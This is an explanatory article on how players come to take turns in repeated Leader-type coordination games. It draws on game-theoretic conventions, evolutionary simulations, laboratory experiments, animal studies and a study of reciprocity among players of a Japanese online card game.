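Strict alternation leaves the player who took first slightly ahead. Bhaskar describes a way to remove the difference. After the first success, the other player takes until its discounted total is higher, then the first player takes until it is ahead again, and so on. If A takes first in the chore and δ = 0.9, the order of takers begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B.

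For very patient players, this procedure approaches the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with A and grows by repeatedly adding a copy of itself with the letters swapped, giving AB, then ABBA, then ABBABAAB. Kuzmics and colleagues show that this sequence is the most even division for all sufficiently high discount factors. They also point out that no strategy with a finite number of internal states can produce it, whereas alternation is among the simplest strategies.

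In Bhaskar's analysis of the infinitely repeated Battle of the Sexes, the best convention for impatient players, whose discount factor δ is at most 1/2, lets the first player take one good turn and then yield for ever, because that turn is worth at least as much as all later ones together. When δ is above 1/2, infinitely many sequences of turns give the players exactly equal totals, so each has to guess which sequence the other has in mind. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) restates the wider conclusion that efficient symmetric equilibria must be egalitarian when the players disagree about who should get which role.

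In the chore, exact equality would raise the average payoff at δ = 0.9 only from 3.681 to 3.685. Lau and Mui also compute only a modest gain, and suggest that this and the complexity of such sequences may explain why experimenters seldom see them. Kuzmics and colleagues found that participants in two- and three-player laboratory games overwhelmingly shared the payoffs by simple rotation.

AI researchers have also studied randomising first and following a convention afterwards. *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) extends Bhaskar's two-player version to any number of agents competing for any number of identical resources.

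### Tit-for-tat and mistaken moves

In the alternating part of Lau and Mui's rule, each player copies the other's last move, which is tit-for-tat. The rule differs from tit-for-tat only after both players make the same move.

| Last round (self, other) | Tit-for-tat | Lau and Mui's rule in the chore, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| took, yielded | yield | yield |
| yielded, took | take | take |
| both yielded | yield | take with probability 0.502 |
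| both took | take | take with probability 0.502 |

That difference makes tit-for-tat a poor guide to Leader. Two copies that both start by yielding will yield forever and get 1 task each per round. If they start with different moves, they alternate and average 4 tasks each. Browning and Colman, whose simulations produced alternation among evolving strategies, make this point in Cognition and Culture's *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking*. A pair of penguins that both went foraging, or both sat on the eggs, could not use tit-for-tat to start taking turns, but could use it to continue turns already begun.

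Two tit-for-tat agents that yield in every round of the chore earn only a quarter of what they could. An experimenter might mistake this for good cooperation, which it would be in Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma.

Errors also have opposite effects in the two games. If two tit-for-tat players have both been yielding and A takes by accident, B takes in the next round while A yields, and they alternate from then on. This alternation lowers their payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma but raises them in Leader.

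The next mistake ends the alternation. If B takes when it should yield, both agents have just taken, so each copies the other and they keep clashing. If A yields when it should take, both go back to yielding. Either pattern lasts until another error occurs. When mistakes in either direction are equally likely, a tit-for-tat pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter with both yielding and a quarter with both taking. The average payoff in the chore is 2.25, and it doesn't improve as errors become rarer, because the agents stay longer in every pattern.

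Lau and Mui's rule recovers from mistakes much better. If B takes by mistake on its bad turn, both agents get 0 in that round. They then randomise, and on average their moves differ again two rounds after the mistake. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the average payoff falls only from 4 to about 3.87.

A fixed schedule, with one agent taking in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, scores slightly higher still, at 3.93, because each mistake spoils only one round. But both agents must agree on who has the odd rounds and keep the same count. If one agent loses count by a round, the two will clash or both yield in every round until something resets them. Randomising after matching moves corrects this without either agent needing to know what went wrong.

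Neill examines the same difficulty in his turn-taking version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and finds strategies with short memories that coordinate turns despite noise. He argues that a good strategy should alternate with a copy of itself and take continually against a player who always yields or always takes. Taking continually against a constant taker suits his game but not Leader, where yielding is the better reply, so turn-takers in Leader have a different weakness.

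### Dominance is stable too

Suppose one agent always leaves the repair to the other, and the other always does it. Their play in every round is then an equilibrium of the single-round game, so this permanent dominance is an equilibrium of the repeated game at any discount factor, just as alternation is.

LaPorte and colleagues give exact conditions for alternation and dominance when the players use strategies that remember one round. In any Leader game, alternation meets these conditions whatever the players do after matching moves. Dominance also requires that the taker not give way too often after a clash, because otherwise the yielder could gain by taking until the taker gave way. In the chore with δ = 0.9, dominance is stable only if each player would yield after a clash at most one time in six.

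Patterns in which both agents yield every round, or both take every round, are not stable in this sense. An agent that takes at random with probability 2/7 in every round averages 15/7, or about 2.14, per round whatever the other agent does. A self-interested agent that understood the game would therefore not settle for 1 per round from mutual yielding or 0 from mutual taking. Agents that follow a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat can still get stuck in these patterns, and a contest over the better role can produce a long run of clashes.

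Dominance can arise when one agent never yields. Against Lau and Mui's rule, such an agent earns only about 1.7 per round, because its partner keeps trying to take its own turns. The partner earns about 1. If the partner gives up and always yields, it earns 3 and the stubborn agent earns 5. A partner that learns from its own payoffs would therefore have good reason to give up. Holding out makes sense only if the stubborn agent might eventually yield.

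A player in Leader therefore has little to fear from betrayal of the kind found in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner profits by taking when it was supposed to yield. In Leader, a player who does that is immediately worse off. The more serious risks are stalemate, in which both players keep making the same move as each other, and monopoly, in which one player gets the better role every time and the other has no profitable way to object.

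Another risk, which the model leaves out, is that the player in the better role may be able to use it to change the game, as Lau and Mui note. For example, a country might refuse to let another chair an international committee first, even with a promise of rotation, if the first chair could rewrite the rules. Taking turns works best when having the better role now gives a player no extra power over who has it later.

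### When one player moves first

In many exchanges, the agents choose one after the other. If agent B can see agent A's move before choosing, the symmetry problem disappears, and a pair that intends to alternate can start at once, with A taking the better role first. Even B, which has to wait for that role, then averages 3.95 at δ = 0.9, more than the 3.68 it would expect from randomising.

Seeing the other's move does not settle who gets the better role in later rounds. If A commits first every time and neither agent looks beyond the current round, A always takes the better role, which is dominance. If the agents alternate committing first, the same short-sighted agents take turns without trying to. LaPorte and colleagues find that when alternation or dominance is an equilibrium between one-round-memory strategies in a simultaneous game, it remains an equilibrium when one player sees the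 other's move.

Their method also makes this easy to check. Against a strategy that remembers one round, the player who sees the current move needs to consider only four responses: always yield, always take, copy the move, or do the opposite. If none of these improves the player's payoff, no more complex response will.

The guarantee does not hold for longer memories. In one of the paper's examples, a Snowdrift game, the players yield as long as nobody has taken in the last two rounds, and otherwise randomise. Triggering the random phase hurts a player who cannot see the other's move, but a player who can see it gains by taking once and then doing the opposite of whatever the other does. Lau and Mui's rule also responds to deviations by randomising, but an agent cannot gain this way in the chore. If it provoked a clash, or yielded on its good turn, to exploit the random phase, it would end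 up about 3.5 tasks worse off.

*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) studies a different kind of sequential play. Players take turns deciding whether to give up some payoff to give the partner a larger benefit, and each decision has its own payoff. If players make no errors, the strategies with one-round memory that sustain full cooperation are the same as in simultaneous play. If they make errors, every stable cooperative strategy has to randomise after both players have refused to help. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, so other strategies can spread, at no disadvantage, through a population that uses them.

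These particular strategies do not carry over to Leader. In Park and colleagues' game, T + S always equals R + P, and players do best by helping at every opportunity. In Leader, T + S is always larger than R + P. Moving at different times also makes cooperation harder in Park and colleagues' game, because the two players look back on different sets of recent moves, whereas in Leader a difference in timing can break the symmetry.

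Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, conjecture that the difference between simultaneous and alternating play shrinks as players remember more rounds, because the partner's latest move becomes a smaller part of what they know. The conjecture is about how strategies adapt in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Leader, the latest move would probably matter just as much however many rounds players remembered, because a player who has just seen the other take knows that yielding is the better reply.

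## Does turn-taking arise without planning or language?

Lau and Mui's rule shows that two players can start taking turns without talking, but not that anyone would come to play this way. Researchers have looked for turn-taking in simulated populations, where strategies spread only because they score well, and among people playing repeated games without exchanging messages. It appears in both settings, though far from always. Among people, it often begins because one player had the idea from the start.

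### Selection without foresight

Browning and Colman used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. Such a program stores each strategy as a string of "genes", has the strategies play each other, and copies those with higher scores into the next generation more often. It also changes some genes at random and swaps stretches of genes between strategies. None of the simulated players reasons about the game or sends messages.

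Steady mutual yielding evolved in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, and alternation evolved in Leader and Battle of the Sexes. Where pairs alternated, nearly the whole population ended up with genes for making a different move from their partner's. Browning and Colman suggest that selection can produce alternation without insight or communication when a game's equilibria give the two players different roles.

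The chore from the earlier sections, with T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0, shows how this could work. Suppose every agent in a population takes at random with probability 4/7, as in the mixed equilibrium. Every strategy averages 15/7 tasks per round against such agents, so a mutant that follows Lau and Mui's rule does no worse than the others. If two of these mutants meet, they soon alternate and average nearly 4 tasks per round, which gives the rule an advantage. Tit-for-tat starts at a slight disadvantage among constant takers in Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in its first round with each of them.

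Whether alternation spreads can depend on the starting population and on who plays with whom. Suppose instead that 4/7 of the agents always take and 3/7 always yield. These agents also average 15/7, or about 2.14. A mutant that follows Lau and Mui's rule, and takes half the time after both agents make the same move, averages only 1 task per round against a constant taker. Against a constant yielder it averages 7/3, because it keeps offering turns that the other doesn't use. Its overall average is 11/7, or about 1.57. To match the others' average, it would have to play its own kind in 4 of every 17 games.

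Whether turn-taking arises also depends on the exact payoffs. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues conjecture that players tend to alternate when T + S is more than twice the better of the two payoffs for matching moves, and otherwise settle on the same move. This is the condition for Stark's "turn-taking phase". Only some Snowdrift games meet it. This may explain why, in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) found turn-taking in Snowdrift, while Browning and Colman found steady mutual yielding.

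### Memory and grouping

Alternation does not need a complicated strategy. In *Reciprocity phase in various 2 × 2 games by agents* (2011), each agent's strategy is only five binary digits, enough for an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. The agents in Miyaji and colleagues' simulations also remember just one round, but their population is spatially structured, so each agent interacts only with certain others. This combination supported steady mutual yielding in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with a strong temptation to take, and turn-taking in Snowdrift.

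*Reciprocity phase in various 2 × 2 games by agents* gives each agent two separate groups, one of possible partners and one of agents whose strategies it can copy. Most earlier models treated these as a single group. They can differ in real life too, for example when people deal mostly with their neighbours but pick up habits from strangers online.

When agents copied each other within tighter groups, turn-taking increased, provided the groups they played in were fairly loose. Playing in tighter groups increased the other kind of reciprocity, steady mutual yielding, when the groups for copying were fairly tight. A population structure that helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore may not help in Leader.

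The paper also mentions Tanimoto's suggestion that turn-taking could help explain why animal communication, including human language, evolved. On this view, the need to coordinate turns came first and gave animals a reason to communicate.

### When a fight decides who goes first

Animals competing for food or mates can also break the symmetry by fighting. In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues simulated animals that repeatedly compete for a resource only one can have. Taking here means being ready to fight. If only one animal is ready, it gets the resource without a fight. If neither is, chance decides who gets it. If both are, they fight, which lowers both their payoffs, and the winner gets the resource.

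Each animal inherits a number that determines how the last result changes its readiness to fight the same opponent. All animals start out fully ready, so each pair begins with a fight, which breaks the symmetry between them. At one extreme of this number, the winner loses all its readiness and the loser keeps its own, so the loser takes the resource unopposed next time and the two alternate from then on. At the other extreme, the winner stays ready and the loser gives up, which produces lasting dominance.

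Franz and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 5,000 generations each, with 1,000 groups of ten animals. They varied the value of the resource from 1 to 10, where a round of fighting between two equally strong opponents takes 1 from each. Turn-taking evolved only at values up to 4, and even there some runs led to dominance instead. At higher values, every run led to dominance.

Animals that seek dominance fight long enough to find out who is stronger, while turn-takers only need the fight to produce a winner and a loser, so they give up quickly. This puts them at a disadvantage against dominance-seekers, but they waste little on fights with each other. Each strategy therefore does better when it is already common, and can keep the other out. As the resource becomes more valuable, dominance-seekers evolve to fight longer and win more often against turn-takers, until turn-taking can no longer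 survive.

Turn-taking survived at higher resource values when animals judged each other's strength less accurately, met fewer times or lived in larger groups. Dominance here depends on identifying the stronger animal in each pair, and all three changes make that harder.

If the resource in this game is worth *V*, then T is *V*, S is 0 and R is *V*/2 on average, so T + S equals 2R. Taking turns therefore gains nothing over steady mutual yielding, and its only benefit is avoiding fights. In Leader, turn-taking also avoids the loss from both players yielding, so one might expect it to evolve more easily there.

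### Two drivers and a freeway

In experiments, people can need a lot of trial and error before they start taking turns. Helbing and colleagues asked 24 pairs to choose between a freeway and a side road for at least 300 rounds. If both players took the freeway, each got 0 points, and if both took the side road, each lost 200. If they chose differently, the one on the freeway got 300 and the other lost 100. Two players who take turns on the freeway each average 100 points per round.

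Stark calls this game Route Choice. It is harder than Leader because the freeway is always the better choice in a single round. To start taking turns, one player has to give up 100 points so that the other can gain 300, with no assurance of getting anything back.

In the first 50 rounds, average payoffs were near 0 because most players took the freeway. By rounds 250 to 300, many players averaged 100. Seventeen of the 24 pairs reached lasting alternation. In a pair that Helbing and colleagues present as representative, it began only after about 220 rounds. Three of the 24 pairs alternated in longer blocks instead of switching every round.

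Helbing and colleagues also calculated how long a pair takes to swap roles by chance. The players must start on different roads and both change in the same round. If they change roads in fractions *r*₁ and *r*₂ of rounds, the average wait is 2/(*r*₁*r*₂) rounds. Two players who each change in one round out of five wait 50 rounds, and two who each change in one out of ten wait 200. The formula fitted the experiments well. Some players changed roads so rarely that their pair never began taking turns.

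One swap was often not enough, since the player on the freeway gains by staying there. Helbing and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that about half of the successful pairs needed more than seven swaps before alternation lasted. The best predictor of success was how readily a pair's players left the freeway after both had used it.

The instructions explained the payoffs to these players and told them that everyone could average 100 points through "variable, situation-dependent decisions". Players who received this hint changed roads 75 percent more often than those in control experiments. By the formula, if both players in a pair change roads that much more often, their wait falls to about a third.

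For most players, the hard part was discovering the idea of taking turns. When Helbing and colleagues formed a group of four from two pairs that had already learned to alternate, the group quickly found a way to take turns. Groups that included inexperienced players had much more trouble.

### Teaching by giving the first turn away

Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied how players pass this idea on. They had 192 participants in Hong Kong play the fishing-spot game from the earlier section, with the good spot worth more than twice as much as the poor one. Each participant played seven repeated games, each with a new partner. After every round there was a 9/10 chance of another, so a game lasted ten rounds on average.

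| | T | P | S | R | Loss from yielding to a taker | Gain per round from alternating instead of both taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | 98 | 49 | 42 | 21 | 7 | 21 |
| High conflict | 120 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The average payoff from alternating is 70 in both versions. In the high-conflict version, however, a player who yields first loses more and gains less if the partner also takes turns.

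Turn-taking was frequent in both versions and more common under low conflict. Pairs that took turns most often started right away, with one player yielding in the first round and the other in the second. Participants who had taken turns with an earlier partner were more likely to yield first, especially to someone who had never taken turns. Once both players had experience of turn-taking, the difference between the two versions disappeared.

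Cason and colleagues call such an offer teaching. They can identify it because yielding in their game always lowers a player's own payoff in that round, so a player who alternates between yielding and taking is probably doing so to gain in later rounds. Teaching would be harder to recognise in Leader, where yielding is also the cautious move and a partner can't easily tell whether a player who yields is offering a turn or avoiding a clash.

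Turn-taking also appears in Snowdrift experiments. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996) compared a two-person version with games between and within teams. Cason and colleagues cite this study as an earlier laboratory example of turn-taking.

### Taking turns or giving in

In Battle of the Sexes, as in Leader, a player gains by yielding to someone who takes, so a pair can stop clashing either by taking turns or by settling into dominance, where one player always takes. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, had pairs play Battle of the Sexes for 40 rounds. With equal payoffs, when one player took and the other yielded, the taker got 15 and the yielder got 9, and matching moves paid nothing. With unequal payoffs, one player got 20 for taking and 9 for yielding, the other got 17 and 10, and matching moves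 paid 3 each. In some sessions, players knew only their own payoffs. Each of the four conditions had 20 or 21 pairs.

| Payoffs | Knew the other's payoffs | Alternated (average starting round) | Same player kept taking (average starting round) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | yes | 40% (8.25) | 30% (5.5) | 30% |
| Unequal | yes | 40% (8.4) | 55% (8.3) | 5% |
| Equal | no | 29% (7.5) | 52% (10.8) | 19% |
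| Unequal | no | 5% (18) | 65% (10.4) | 30% |

Pairs that took turns usually started within ten rounds, much sooner than the drivers did. Turn-taking was less common when players didn't know each other's payoffs, presumably because a player who can't see what the other gains from the better role has less reason to think of sharing it.

The table probably overstates dominance. Arifovic and Ledyard classified each pair by its last four rounds, so a pair that swapped roles every five rounds could count as one in which the same player kept taking. They report that something like this happened in 16 percent of their experiments. Also, the 5 percent in the last row represents a single pair.

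They then compared these results with a learning model. Each simulated player keeps a collection of short plans, tries small changes to them, and drops those that would have earned little against its partner's past moves. The player doesn't know its partner's payoffs. With equal payoffs and plans only one move long, 96 percent of simulated pairs settled into dominance and none alternated. Plans of up to two moves made alternation possible, but only 5 percent of pairs reached it. Longer plans made things worse, because the players had more trouble settling on compatible ones.

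The share of pairs that alternated rose sharply, to 91 percent, when one of the two players started with a plan to take and yield in turn. When both started with this plan, only 61 percent of pairs alternated, because both players began by taking and then kept making the same move at the same time. If 15 percent of all players start with the plan, the model predicts alternation in about 28 percent of pairs, close to the 29 percent of human pairs who alternated when payoffs were equal and neither player knew the other's.

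The laboratory records fit this explanation. In a typical pair that quickly took turns, one player alternated from the first round and the other soon joined in. People can therefore learn turn-taking without language, but they seem to do it mostly by following a partner who already had it in mind. Browning and Colman's result doesn't contradict this, because selection acts on a whole population over many generations, while a pair in the laboratory has only 40 rounds.

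### Watching the other player move

Players who can't talk may still be able to see what the other is about to do. In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) tested this with 284 pairs recruited online. In their game, "Battle of the Exes", two people who have split up want to visit different coffee shops, and one shop is better. Each player steered an on-screen marker towards one of two targets. One paid 1 cent and the other paid 2 or 4 cents, depending on the condition. If both players went to the same target, neither got anything.

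In half of the conditions, both players chose a target secretly and could not change course. In the other half, they saw each other move and could turn at any time. Pairs that could see each other earned 84 percent of the possible total, compared with about 70 percent for the others. Matching choices paid nothing, so these are also the shares of rounds in which the players went to different targets. In the single-round mixed equilibrium, players would go to different targets in only 44 percent of rounds with the 2-cent target and 32 percent with the 4-cent target, so even the pairs that could not see each other had learned to coordinate.

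Visible movement also made the results more equal when the gap between payoffs was large. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness by dividing the number of times the less successful player got the better target by the number of times the other player did. With the 4-cent target, this ratio averaged 0.69 for pairs that could see each other and 0.51 for pairs that could not. With the 2-cent target, the averages were 0.69 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

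Some pairs shared the better target without alternating. The computer placed it randomly at the top or bottom of the screen in each round. If one player always went to the top and the other always went to the bottom, they never clashed, and each got the better target about half the time. Neither player had to remember whose turn it was. Pairs that chose blindly used this solution more often than pairs that could see each other.

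Pairs that could see each other played more regularly when the gap between the targets was larger. Hawkins and Goldstone measured how hard each round was to predict from the one before, with lower scores meaning a more regular pattern. Among these pairs, the average score was 0.71 with the 2-cent target and 0.56 with the 4-cent target. Among pairs that could not see each other, the gap made almost no difference (0.61 and 0.62).

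The players' movements suggest why. When both headed for the better target, one usually turned away before they collided. At first, these contests lasted longer when the better target was worth 4 cents than when it was worth 2, but after about a fifth of the rounds they were shorter. Players with little at stake could resolve each round separately, while those with more at stake had good reason to settle on a lasting pattern. The two groups earned the same share of the possible total, so a pair with an irregular pattern is not necessarily coordinating badly.

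Higher stakes had the opposite effect in Franz and colleagues' simulations, where they led to dominance. In those simulations, the whole resource became more valuable, so it was worth fighting longer to win it. In Battle of the Exes, only the gap between the two roles' rewards grew, and neither player could beat the other by holding out to the end.

### Changing payoffs, new partners and mistakes

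Most of these simulations and experiments use the same payoffs in every round. In practice, a turn may be worth much more on one day than on another. *Which Way to Cooperate* studies players who each know only their own value for entering a market and can't communicate it. They can take turns, or each can enter only when their value is high enough.

Which rule is better depends on how much players lose when they clash by both entering. Suppose entering is worth either 9 or 1 to each player, with equal probability. Taking turns earns the pair an average of 5 per round. If each player instead enters only when their value is 9, the pair averages 6.75 if a clash gives each player half that value, but only 4.5 if it gives them nothing. Turn-taking is therefore safer when players lose a lot in a clash, as in Leader, but it can waste turns on players who gain little from them.

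The assumption that pairs last is even more important. Turn-taking depends on what happened in the last round with the same partner, and Hawkins and Goldstone point out that it is unclear how it would work if partners kept changing. Cason and colleagues' participants carried the idea of taking turns to new partners but had to work out each time who would go first. A convention based on something both players can see, such as each person's side of the screen, might survive a change of partner more easily.

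Mistakes are also rare in most of these models. Neill, for instance, assumed that the chance of an error was close to zero. In the chore, one wrong move in a hundred does little harm to a pair that follows Lau and Mui's rule, but one in ten lowers the pair's average from 4 tasks per round to about 3.07.

There is little evidence from animals. Cason and colleagues cite an experiment by Harcourt and colleagues in which pairs of sticklebacks, a small fish, solved problems of coordination and conflict by taking turns. Neill uses the same fish as his clearest example of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because two sticklebacks that inspect a predator do best by swimming forward together. Even within one species, the situation seems to determine which kind of cooperation is useful.

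Franz and colleagues knew of no study that had looked for turn-taking over resources that one animal can keep from another. They suggest that biologists may have overlooked it because groups that take turns have no clear ranking, and biologists expect the same of animals that grab what they can and rarely fight. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether the animals win in a regular order.

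*Turn-taking in cooperative offspring care* (Savage, Browning and Manica, 2017) examines whether animals that take turns feeding their young respond to each other or only appear to. If two parents each need ten minutes to find food, neither can return straight away, so their visits will often alternate even if neither pays attention to the other.

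## What happened when people faced a Leader-like choice in an online game?

People in these experiments could not choose their partners and could do little except take or yield. Takano and colleagues looked for reciprocity among players of Girl Friend BETA, who had much more freedom. The rules of this Japanese online card game happened to create a choice similar to Leader. All three researchers worked for CyberAgent, which developed and published the game, so they had records of the players' actions.

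### The enemy that nobody wants to finish off

For two weeks in spring 2013, players competed for "event points" by attacking large enemies with decks of cards they had collected. Those with the most points won the best prizes. A player who found an enemy could call for help from their group of up to 50 members, and anyone who answered earned one and a half times the usual points. Each attack used a quarter of a player's full energy. Energy came back for free over time, or players could get more by buying a 100-yen item.

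Attacks earned points in proportion to the damage they did, so the last blow against an enemy with almost no strength left earned very little, though it used as much energy as any other attack. Nobody in the fight could start another fight until the enemy was defeated or left, and an undefeated enemy took one to two hours to leave. Everyone wanted the enemy gone but preferred that somebody else finish it off.

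Players yield by striking the last blow and take by waiting. Suppose a normal attack would earn each of two players 1,000 points, but the enemy has so little strength left that the last blow will earn only 200. The player who strikes gives up about 800 points, and both can then move on. If both wait, each may lose up to two hours.

The first blow ends the fight, so the two players cannot both yield and there is no R. The remaining order, T > S > P, fits Snowdrift and Hero as well as Leader, so behaviour in the game can show how people share an unpopular job but nothing specific to Leader. Players also acted in real time and could see what their group was doing, so a player who got tired of waiting could still strike.

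Takano and colleagues derived the payoff order from the rules rather than measuring it. They note one exception, a player who is about to go to sleep. That player loses little by striking because the energy comes back by morning, so S is larger than T.

### Measuring yielding and reciprocity

Takano and colleagues identified yielding in the records by dividing the points from each attack by that player's median. They counted an attack as cooperative if the result was 0.40 or less. For a player whose median attack earns 1,000 points, any attack that earns 400 or fewer counts as cooperative.

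Comparing players only with themselves allows for differences in strength, but it misses some cases of yielding. If a weaker player who typically earns 400 points finishes the enemy off for 200, the ratio is 0.5 and the attack doesn't count as yielding, although the others benefit just as much. That player also gives up only 200 points, while the stronger one would give up 800. The two would earn the most in total if the weaker one always finished the enemy off, so taking turns would lower their total, which it doesn't in Leader.

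For each pair, Takano and colleagues then divided the smaller of the two players' counts of cooperative attacks by the larger. If each player made four for the other, the score is 1. If one made six and the other two, it is 1/3, and if one made five and the other none, it is 0. The order of the attacks doesn't affect the score, so a pair in which one player yields four times and then the other yields four times scores the same as a pair that alternates strictly. A high score therefore means that favours went both ways, but not necessarily that the players took turns. The paper doesn't explain which player a last blow counted as helping when several were waiting.

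The most common score was 0, which means one player had yielded and the other had not returned the favour. This may understate how reciprocal the players were, because the analysis covered only the last three and a half days of the event, and a pair with a single cooperative attack between them can only score 0.

Takano and colleagues counted every pair that scored above 0 as reciprocal, which is a lenient rule. If two players fought ten enemies together and tossed a coin each time to decide who struck the last blow, they would count as reciprocal 511 times out of 512. Passing depends heavily on how often a pair plays together.

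### Did reciprocity pay?

Takano and colleagues used regressions, which estimate how an outcome differs with one factor when the other measured factors are the same. The first covered 5,000 players who had spent money on the game. Among players with the same spending and level, each additional reciprocal relationship was associated with about 16 percent more event points, the same difference associated with about 55 percent more spending.

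However, the regression did not include time spent playing. Energy comes back for free, so someone who logs in ten times a day can attack far more often than someone who logs in twice, even if they spend the same amount. The more frequent player also shares more fights with other group members, which gives them more chances to form a "reciprocal" pair. Reciprocity may explain some of the 16 percent, but the data can't show how much.

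A second regression used data from 30,000 pairs to test what predicted how often one player yielded to the other. Players yielded about 1.2 percent more often for each cooperative attack they received from the other player and about 0.2 percent more often for each message, so nearly six messages went with the same increase as one cooperative attack. The number of messages a player sent had no clear connection with how often that player yielded.

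The messages were at most 30 Japanese characters long and mostly expressed enthusiasm, acknowledgement or encouragement. They had almost no effect on the game. Takano and colleagues conclude that both cooperation and messages helped create reciprocal relationships. But the regression compares totals from the same few days and does not account for which came first. If players often thanked someone for finishing off an enemy, those who yielded more would receive more messages even if the messages did not influence them.

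As printed, the regression also controls for the wrong measures of players' general activity. To predict help from A to B, it should control for how much A helps everyone and how much B receives from everyone, but it uses how much A receives and how much B gives. If this is more than a notation error, the regression has not properly separated reciprocity from general helpfulness. If the error is in the labels for who helped whom, the finding about messages is reversed, and the players who yielded were the ones who sent them.

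Pairs yielded to each other about 10 percent less for each additional group member. Takano and colleagues say that the effects of cooperation and messages were stronger in smaller groups, but the regression tested only whether pairs in larger groups yielded less overall. They would do so even without reciprocity, because each player's last blows are spread over more partners.

Players also had to decide whether to answer calls for help against strong enemies, where helping brought a large reward no matter who had called. They still favoured group members with whom they had exchanged cooperative attacks and messages. Each cooperative attack was associated with about 0.7 percent more help, and each message with 0.7 to 0.9 percent more. When helping required no sacrifice, messages were about as strongly associated with help as cooperative attacks were, but the association was much weaker for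 messages when helping meant giving up points. Takano and colleagues suggest that giving uncooperative players lower priority worked as a punishment. But the players may not have intended to punish anyone, since a preference for familiar partners would have the same effect.

### Did helpful players just end up together?

Helpful players might also gather in the same groups, where they would often help each other without keeping track of favours. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* (Takano, Wada and Fukuda, 2015) examined this possibility in the same game over the same days, with 35,071 players in 6,234 groups. In a sample of 2,500 groups, about a third had no cooperators. Cooperators left their groups more often than other members, perhaps to look for more helpful ones.

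Chance could explain much of this pattern. About 21 percent of players were cooperators and groups averaged 5.6 players, so if cooperators had joined groups at random, roughly a quarter of groups would have had none, and more if group sizes varied a lot. The regression on pairs allowed for differences between groups, so clustering is unlikely to explain why help went both ways within pairs.

It is harder to rule out that cooperators did better because they played more. Within mixed groups, they earned more points than noncooperators, and more points per yen spent, even though a player who always lets others strike the last blow should earn more. Takano and colleagues suggest that cooperators benefited because players chose whom to help. But cooperators may also have used more free energy by playing more, which would raise both their points and their points per yen.

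### Newcomers and their messages

Players who join a group have no history with its members, so they have to start reciprocal relationships from scratch. *Lightweight Interactions for Reciprocal Cooperation in a Social Network Game* (Takano, Wada and Fukuda, 2016) compared players in their first 48 hours in a new group with established members over 48 hours from a random moment. The study counted direct messages to one player, messages to the whole group and posts on the group's forum. The table shows how much more often a player yielded, and how much more help that player received, for each additional message or cooperative attack.

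| One more | Newcomer yields | Established member yields | Newcomer receives help | Established member receives help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message sent | +13% | +1% | +0.8% | +0.05% |
| Group message sent | +41% | +13% | +10% | +5% |
| Forum post | +23% | +5% | +1.7% | no clear difference |
| Cooperative attack | – | – | +18% | +11% |

Newcomers who wrote more also yielded more, and every kind of message was more informative when it came from a newcomer than from an established member. Takano and colleagues conclude that people use light, risk-free contact to make strangers more likely to cooperate with them. They consider the messages reliable signals, although nothing prevented an exploiter from sending them.

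Newcomers' messages were much more closely associated with their own behavior than with the help they received. Each direct message a newcomer sent was associated with 13 percent more yielding by that newcomer but less than 1 percent more help from others. A newcomer would have to send about 20 direct messages to match the extra help associated with a single cooperative attack. Group members seem to have responded mainly to newcomers' actions, which they could see on their screens.

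The comparison with established members is unreliable because the two sets of players probably differed greatly in activity. A player who has just changed groups is certainly playing, while the 48 hours measured from a random moment for an established member may include long periods away from the game. In the regression for help received, newcomers got about 140 times as much help as established members with the same behaviour, and a gap that large is very unlikely to reflect how well groups treated them.

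The regression for yielding has no separate term for being a newcomer, so if newcomers were generally more active, that difference could appear as an effect of their messages. The regression for help received has this term, and newcomers' messages still matter more in it, but the effects are much smaller. Neither regression covers newcomers beyond 48 hours, so the study can't show whether early messages led to lasting relationships.

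### Messages as social grooming

Takano and colleagues compare the messages to grooming among apes, which build and maintain relationships by cleaning each other's fur. Grooming is hard to fake because it takes time and benefits the animal that receives it. Human groups are too large for people to give everyone that much attention. On this view, people developed quicker ways to bond, such as eye contact and gossip, and the game's messages serve the same purpose.

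*Limitations of Time Resources in Human Relationships Determine Social Structures* (2016) later developed the idea, proposing that people use light contact to start new relationships and keep up weak ones, and more elaborate contact to maintain strong ones. Takano (2018), in *Two types of social grooming methods depending on the trade-off*, tested a related idea on 13 datasets, including face-to-face contact, phone calls, social networks and grooming among baboons. His model is *C* = *Nm*ᵃ, where *C* is the total effort a person puts into contacts, *N* is the number of relationships and *m* is their average strength, measured in days of contact.

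When *a* is large, people who have stronger relationships can keep far fewer of them. For the same total effort, doubling the average strength reduces the number of relationships by about two thirds for wall posts on one social network, where *a* was 1.56, but by only about 17 percent for face-to-face contact, where *a* was 0.26. Light contact, such as wall posts, is therefore better suited to having many weak relationships, which fits a newcomer who greets a whole group at once. But most of the other values of *a* were much closer to 1, and several were not clearly different from it, so the boundary between the two kinds of contact is uncertain.

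### Do cheap first steps lead to costly help?

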